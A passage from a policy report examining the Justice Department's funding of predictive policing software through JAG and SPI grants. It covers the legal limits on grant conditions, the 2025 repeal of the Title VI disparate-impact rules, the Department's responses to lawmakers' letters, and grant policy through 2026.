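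The Department could still decline to fund the software without invoking Title VI. This would be fairly easy for SPI, since the Department chooses among competing applications and can favor other projects. It would be harder for JAG, because Congress fixed the formula for distributing the money. In 2017 the Department told JAG applicants that they had to give immigration agents access to their jails, notify them before releasing certain prisoners, and certify that they complied with a federal law on sharing immigration information. Chicago, Philadelphia, Los Angeles and Providence sued. Between 2018 and 2020, four federal appeals courts held that the Department had no authority to impose the access and notice conditions. The appeals court in New York upheld all three conditions in 2020. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict, because the parties dropped the remaining cases after the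 change of administration in 2021.

On the majority view, a pause on every JAG grant that "could be used" for predictive policing would almost certainly fail, because the Department would be withholding an entire allocation over a purchase that most recipients had no plans to make. The penalties Congress has set against JAG money are much smaller. A state that does not meet the federal sex offender registration standards, for instance, loses 10 percent.

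A ban on buying the software with JAG money would be easier to defend in court than the immigration conditions, because it would govern only how recipients spend the grant, not how cities run their jails. Biden's 2022 policing order set a precedent by barring police from using federal funds to buy bayonets, grenade launchers and some other military equipment. The Department has also required JAG recipients who buy body cameras to certify that they have policies for using them. A city could object that Congress listed "technology improvement" among JAG's purposes and left the choice of technology to the recipient. It could also cite the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of Federal control over State and local criminal justice agencies*, under which the act gives no federal official "direction, supervision, or control over any police force". A court might accept that argument against a flat ban. It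 would be less likely to accept it against a requirement to test the software for discrimination first, at least while the disparate-impact rules were in force, since recipients had already agreed to follow them.

The demand for an inventory was the easiest to meet lawfully. JAG applicants must promise to report whatever programme and financial information the Attorney General reasonably requires, and that clearly includes what they bought with the grant.

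### The repeal of the disparate-impact rules

Louisiana had already sued the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over their Title VI rules in 2023 when the lawmakers relied on the disparate-impact regulation. On 22 August 2024 a federal district judge, Cain (2024), permanently barred the Justice Department from enforcing section 42.104(b)(2) against "any entity in the State of Louisiana", or making compliance a condition of a grant. The order covers the police in Shreveport, where the Department had paid for a trial of predictive maps. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana* (2024) quotes Cain as calling the regulations "illegal anywhere in the United States", although he limited his order to Louisiana. The state then asked him to strike down the regulations altogether, and the Justice Department was still opposing that request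 in October 2024, according to the EPA (2025).

The Department reversed its position after President Trump took office. On 23 April 2025 he issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI rules. The Department published its repeal on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. The repeal deleted section 42.104(b)(2) and related language on the siting of facilities, affirmative action and employment. The Department also announced that it would not pursue recipients over disparate impact under Title VI.

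The Department's main legal reason was that an agency may not prohibit by regulation what the statute permits. *Sandoval* gives that argument real support, though the Court left the question open and the regulation had stood for nearly sixty years. The Department added that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, requires courts to find a statute's single best meaning instead of deferring to an agency's reading. It also cited the cost and confusion of compliance.

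The Department's constitutional reason bears more directly on predictive policing. The Department argued that the threat of liability pushes recipients to consider race and balance outcomes between groups, which the Equal Protection Clause forbids in most circumstances. A police department that adjusted its forecasts to equalize patrols between Black and white residents could face that objection. But the signers had asked for tests of each product's accuracy across groups, and a test does not treat anyone differently. A city could also respond to a bad result without using race, such as by removing drug crime from the forecasts. The Department's advice on testing was inconsistent. The law firm Pillsbury points out that Attorney General Pam Bondi had recommended in July 2025 that recipients evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria.

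Critics objected to the result and to the Department's decision to take no public comment, for which it relied on an exception for rules about grants. Harvard EELP warns that claims of intentional discrimination may not cover policies that look neutral and have benign motives but carry forward past discrimination. The 2024 signers describe predictive policing this way.

Litigation in 2026 did not restore the rule. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported a further ruling in the Louisiana case that vacated EPA disparate impact regulations. In October, civil rights groups sued over a similar rollback in lending (Rouzer, 2026), but that case concerns a different statute. Nobody appears to have challenged the Justice Department's repeal. Other agencies have also repealed their rules, including the Department of Transportation (2026), whose repeal took effect on 11 June. Some police departments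 receive highway safety money from that agency, so its rules might otherwise have been a fallback.

### What is left of the argument

The Department still has to review its grantees under Title VI, but now only for intentional discrimination. In the hypothetical city, that would be very hard to prove. The software does not use anyone's race, and the police chief wants fewer burglaries. Even if the chief expects most of the extra stops to fall on Black residents, the Supreme Court's equal protection cases require proof that he chose the software at least partly because of that effect. The 600 extra stops could still serve as evidence, since the Department has said that data on unequal outcomes can help prove intent. The case would be stronger if the city had turned down an equally accurate version with a smaller disparity and could not explain why, but few cities are likely to leave evidence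 of such a decision.

The Justice Department also has fewer attorneys to look for violations. Bloomberg Law's *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026) cites a MacArthur Justice Center report that the Civil Rights Division has lost about three-quarters of its career attorneys since Trump returned to office. Fewer than 20 were investigating state and local police for patterns of constitutional violations, down from more than 70 at the end of 2024.

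The effects rule under the Safe Streets Act survived the December 2025 repeal because the Department amended only its Title VI regulations. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, still carried the Safe Streets rule's explanatory appendix as of its last update check on 21 August 2026. The rule still prohibits police departments that spend JAG money from using methods with a discriminatory effect, but the April 2025 order also makes enforcing it a low priority. A later attorney general could enforce it without writing a new regulation, but would have to defend it against the same statutory and constitutional arguments that the Department used to justify repealing the Title VI rules.

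## How did the Justice Department respond?

The Justice Department took nine months to answer the 2021 letter and left most of its questions unanswered. No public reply to the 2024 letter has turned up, though the Department may have replied privately. Its fullest statement on the subject is a chapter of a December 2024 report on artificial intelligence. There, the Department accepted much of what the lawmakers had said about the risks but did nothing about the grants. Seven weeks later, President Trump revoked the orders that had prompted the report.

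### The 2022 reply

Peter Hyun, an acting assistant attorney general, signed the reply of 14 January 2022. Gizmodo obtained a copy and published its main admission, that BJA "does not have specific records" confirming how many JAG recipients, or the agencies they pass money to, use predictive policing.

Hyun could name five cities that had spent JAG money on predictive policing: Bellingham in Washington, Alhambra and Fremont in California, and Ocala and Temple, which Gizmodo places in Florida. The grants ranged from $12,805 to $774,808. Temple's grant paid for a programme to "identify targets for police intervention". Hyun described the largest grant as buying a "predictive analytics software solution" called "PEN Registers", but a pen register is a device that police use to identify the numbers a phone has called, so that grant may have had little to do with forecasting crime.

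The list was also incomplete. BJA had awarded JAG money in 2013 for the trial of PredPol in San Diego County, but none of the five cities listed is there. When The Markup asked in 2021 which grantees had used Department money for predictive policing, officials named Alhambra and Newark, New Jersey. Newark is missing from Hyun's list, perhaps because its money came through another programme.

The Department lacks some of this information because of how JAG money is distributed. Suppose a state gets $5 million and passes $15,000 of it to a small town's police, who spend it on forecasting software. BJA's award record shows the state and the $5 million. The state's records show the town and perhaps a broad purpose such as "technology improvement". Only the town has an invoice with the product's name on it. In Virginia, an agency that accepts JAG money from the state takes "full responsibility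 for the management of all aspects of the grant", including the accounting, under the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Grant Special Conditions, Reporting Requirements and Project Due Dates* (2026).

This excuses only part of the gap. BJA itself makes the direct awards to local governments, and a simple search would have found the one it listed as "PredPol Crime Prediction Project". For money that goes through the states, the Department could have used its power to require reports on software purchases.

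Hyun presented SPI as the stricter programme. He said that it requires checks on whether a project achieves its intended results, and that researchers also assess the effect on civil rights. SPI had paid for predictive projects in Los Angeles, Chicago and Baton Rouge. The Los Angeles project, LASER, does little to support his case, because the research partner that evaluated it had also helped design it.

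He also cited two symposiums on predictive policing that the Department held in 2009 and 2010, and a guide for police that RAND wrote in 2013 with Department funding. But RAND reported in the guide that very few police departments had evaluated their predictions or what officers did in response, and advised that tools aimed at places would raise "fewer problems" than tools aimed at people. The year after the guide came out, BJA made its second award for LASER, which listed people as well as places.

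Hyun called the Department "steadfastly committed" to civil rights but did not say whether it had ever assessed the tools for compliance with civil rights law, the first question in the 2021 letter. He also did not supply the full account of spending the lawmakers wanted. Wyden told Gizmodo that the Department had chosen not to answer "the majority" of his questions. By 2024, his office said the Department had skipped nearly all the substantive questions in its reply. Wyden had been asking the Department for a meeting since January 2022 and had heard nothing back when Gizmodo published its story that March.

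### The National Academies workshop

President Biden's policing order, Executive Order 14074, required a study of facial recognition and predictive policing, and EPIC gave 21 November 2022 as the deadline for commissioning it. The National Academies of Sciences did the work, publishing a full report on facial recognition in January 2024. For predictive policing, they held a two-day workshop that June. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarizes what the workshop's speakers said and contains no agreed recommendations.

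Nancy La Vigne directed the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department office that had paid for the first planning awards in 2009. She acknowledged that some of the institute's investments in predictive technology had led to unintended outcomes. She said the intention was to find where crime was concentrated so that someone could identify and address the root causes, but in practice the algorithms had fueled a kind of hot spots policing that too often meant over-policing and harmed people of color. The signers had written much the same thing five months earlier.

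La Vigne drew a different conclusion from theirs. She argued that police would still use data to decide where to send officers if the algorithms disappeared, so the field needed guidance on what officers should do when they got there.

Other speakers raised points that complicate any count of the grants. David Weisburd, a criminologist who chaired the planning committee, noted that people often avoid the term "predictive policing" even for tools that fit the usual definition. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected vendors to build prediction into the case management systems police use every day. A department could then acquire forecasting software without deciding to, and an inventory based on grant titles would miss it.

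Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin also told the workshop how two of the best-known federally funded programmes had ended. She said Los Angeles dropped LASER after the police commission's inspector general reviewed it, and Chicago dropped its Strategic Subject List after a similar local investigation. Hyun had described SPI's evaluators as the safeguard, but local watchdogs seem to have done more to stop these programmes.

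### The 2024 report and the letter

The lawmakers had asked for a written answer to their second letter by 1 March 2024. The Hill's *Lawmakers urge DOJ to pull back funding of predictive police tech* mentions a request to the Department for comment but no response. The closest the Department came to a public answer was its report *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), published nine months after the deadline. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required the report, and the Department also used the report's fourth chapter, on predictive policing, to meet a requirement of the policing order.

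The table sets the chapter against the requests that the Office of Senator Ron Wyden published.

| What the signers requested | What the chapter contains |
|---|---|
| An assessment of accuracy across protected groups | No new measurements. The Department advises police to break down their own evaluations by race, national origin, age, gender and disability. |
| An assessment of whether people can interpret the models | A short discussion, which suggests that a simple model may be a better choice than a slightly more accurate "black box". |
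| An assessment of validity, and of how far company secrecy limits it | No new tests of any product. The Department advises police to have outsiders audit models and source code, and to require audits in vendor contracts. |
| A recommendation on whether and how police can use the tools | Detailed advice on how. Police decide whether, after consulting residents and considering alternatives. |
| A pause in grants | None. |
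| An inventory of grants since 2009 | None. |
| Evidence standards that applicants must meet to get funding | None. The Department advises police to test tools before and after they start using them. |
| Reviews of grant recipients, and an end to grants for those that violate Title VI | None. |
| A public record of grants and reviews | None. |

The signers made the last five requests to the Department in its role as a grantmaker and did not ask it to address them in this report. The chapter leaves these requests out, which would matter little if the Department had acted on them elsewhere, but there is no public record that it did.

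The Department mostly agreed with the signers about the risks. It accepted that crime records can reflect past policing patterns and the discretion of individual officers. It added that the records also miss many crimes, since victims reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes and 31.8 percent of property crimes to the police in 2022. It quoted Lum and Isaac's Oakland study to describe the feedback loop, and gave a version for person-based tools, in which a high score leads to more police stops and the stops raise the score. The main difference is that the Department wrote that these things can happen, which fits the evidence better than the signers' claim that they do.

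Some of the advice is also specific enough to use. To avoid feedback loops, the Department suggests that police consider filtering out data produced by officers who were responding to earlier predictions. This is a cruder version of the correction Ensign and colleagues proposed. The Department also recommends letting people, where feasible, find out what data the police hold on them, learn about decisions based on it and ask for corrections. The 2021 signers had asked whether people could challenge such decisions.

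All of this advice is for police departments. For facial recognition, the Department also wrote that federal grantmakers "should require" testing for performance and bias in real-world conditions when they help pay for the software. The predictive policing chapter has no equivalent recommendation, and the Department doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has already tested more than 350 facial recognition algorithms for their ability to pick one face out of many, so a grantmaker can ask for a product's results. No comparable federal programme tests crime forecasts. But the signers had asked the Department to write the missing standards, and it could have used its own advice on audits and evaluation as a reasonable first draft.

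The advice in the report has no legal force. The report ends with a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". A police department could ignore every recommendation without losing federal money, and it would have no assurance that it was complying with Title VI even if it followed them all.

### The Department's case for continued use

The Department argues that a city with few officers or social workers gets more out of them if it knows where to send them, because crime clusters, and violent crime in particular involves a small number of people and places. It adds that the tools only make forecasts, and a city can respond to one with job training or changes to the physical surroundings instead of more patrols. The chapter gives Cincinnati as an example, where police combine hot spot maps with efforts to change whatever makes a place violent. Dallas,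 Newark and several other cities combine a model of risky places with community engagement. The Department presents these approaches as the successors to the criticized tools of the 2010s, but it gives no results for them.

It also cites a forecasting contest that NIJ ran in 2016 with crime data from Portland, Oregon. Simple and sophisticated models were about equally accurate. The Department warns against generalizing from one city, but it sees the result as evidence that the choice of algorithm may matter less than what police do with the forecast. La Vigne had made a similar point at the workshop.

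This is a good reason not to expect much from a ban on the software, but it does little to justify spending federal money on it. The Department cites a study of data from Portland and Cincinnati in which a model built in Microsoft Excel reportedly performed about as well as more expensive commercial ones. A police department that can get a similar forecast from a spreadsheet does not need a federal grant to subscribe to commercial software.

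The signers had also allowed for the point about responses, since their evidence standards would have applied to each product together with its proposed use. The Department could have funded a forecast to guide social workers but refused to fund the same forecast to guide street stops.

### Grant policy since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked both Biden orders. Another order three days later made it federal policy to strengthen American dominance in AI. That April, the Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) still recommended the 2024 report as a "valuable resource" for the field. The revocations did not change any grant rules on predictive policing, because the 2024 report had not created any, but the Department no longer had a presidential instruction to build on the report.

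Nothing public suggests that the terms of JAG or SPI now mention predictive tools, whether to restrict or encourage them. The Department has been slow to issue grant terms of any kind. In July 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) complained that it had missed Congress's 90-day deadline for publishing that year's funding notices. The Department had not yet awarded the previous year's money for many programmes.

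The new grant conditions that drew attention in 2026 were about immigration. In June, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Department was offering cities and police departments nearly $1 billion in public safety grants if local officials would work with federal immigration officers. *The DOJ is doling out local police grants* (Anderson, 2026) reports that $700 million of this was in COPS grants, which can pay for hiring officers and are separate from JAG. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Chicago and Saint Paul sued over similar conditions in November 2025, arguing that the Department had no authority to impose them. If the cities win, a later administration could also find it harder to attach conditions about software.

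The Department has also shown that it can cancel grants quickly. In April 2025 it cited a general regulation on federal awards to end more than 300 awards from the Office of Justice Programs, the parent office of BJA and NIJ, although it reversed some of the terminations a day later. If courts accept that use of the regulation, a future attorney general may be able to drop a predictive policing project from SPI without the Title VI finding that the signers' policy of cutting off grants would have required.

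By mid-2026 the Department was planning to merge the Office of Justice Programs with the COPS office and the Office on Violence Against Women. The House Democrats called the plan illegal, and national police organizations objected to losing a separate COPS office. A single office might keep better records of what police buy, but the Democrats feared that the merger would drive away expert staff, who would be best placed to reconstruct grant records going back to 2009. None of the questions in their letter was about police technology.

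The Department does publish a list of the AI it uses itself, because a 2022 law requires federal agencies to do so. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* counted 315 entries for 2025, up 31 percent in a year. The Department classed 114 of them as "high-impact". Several make predictions about individuals. The Bureau of Prisons estimates how likely new inmates are to misbehave and assigns security levels accordingly, and other tools estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives searches airline travel data for "atypical" routes. The list does not cover software that local police buy with federal grants. Congress could require a similar inventory for grants, which would give the lawmakers the record they asked for in both letters.

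Neither Wyden nor Clarke appears to have publicly raised the issue again since the start of 2025, either in a letter to the Department or in a bill on funding for predictive policing.
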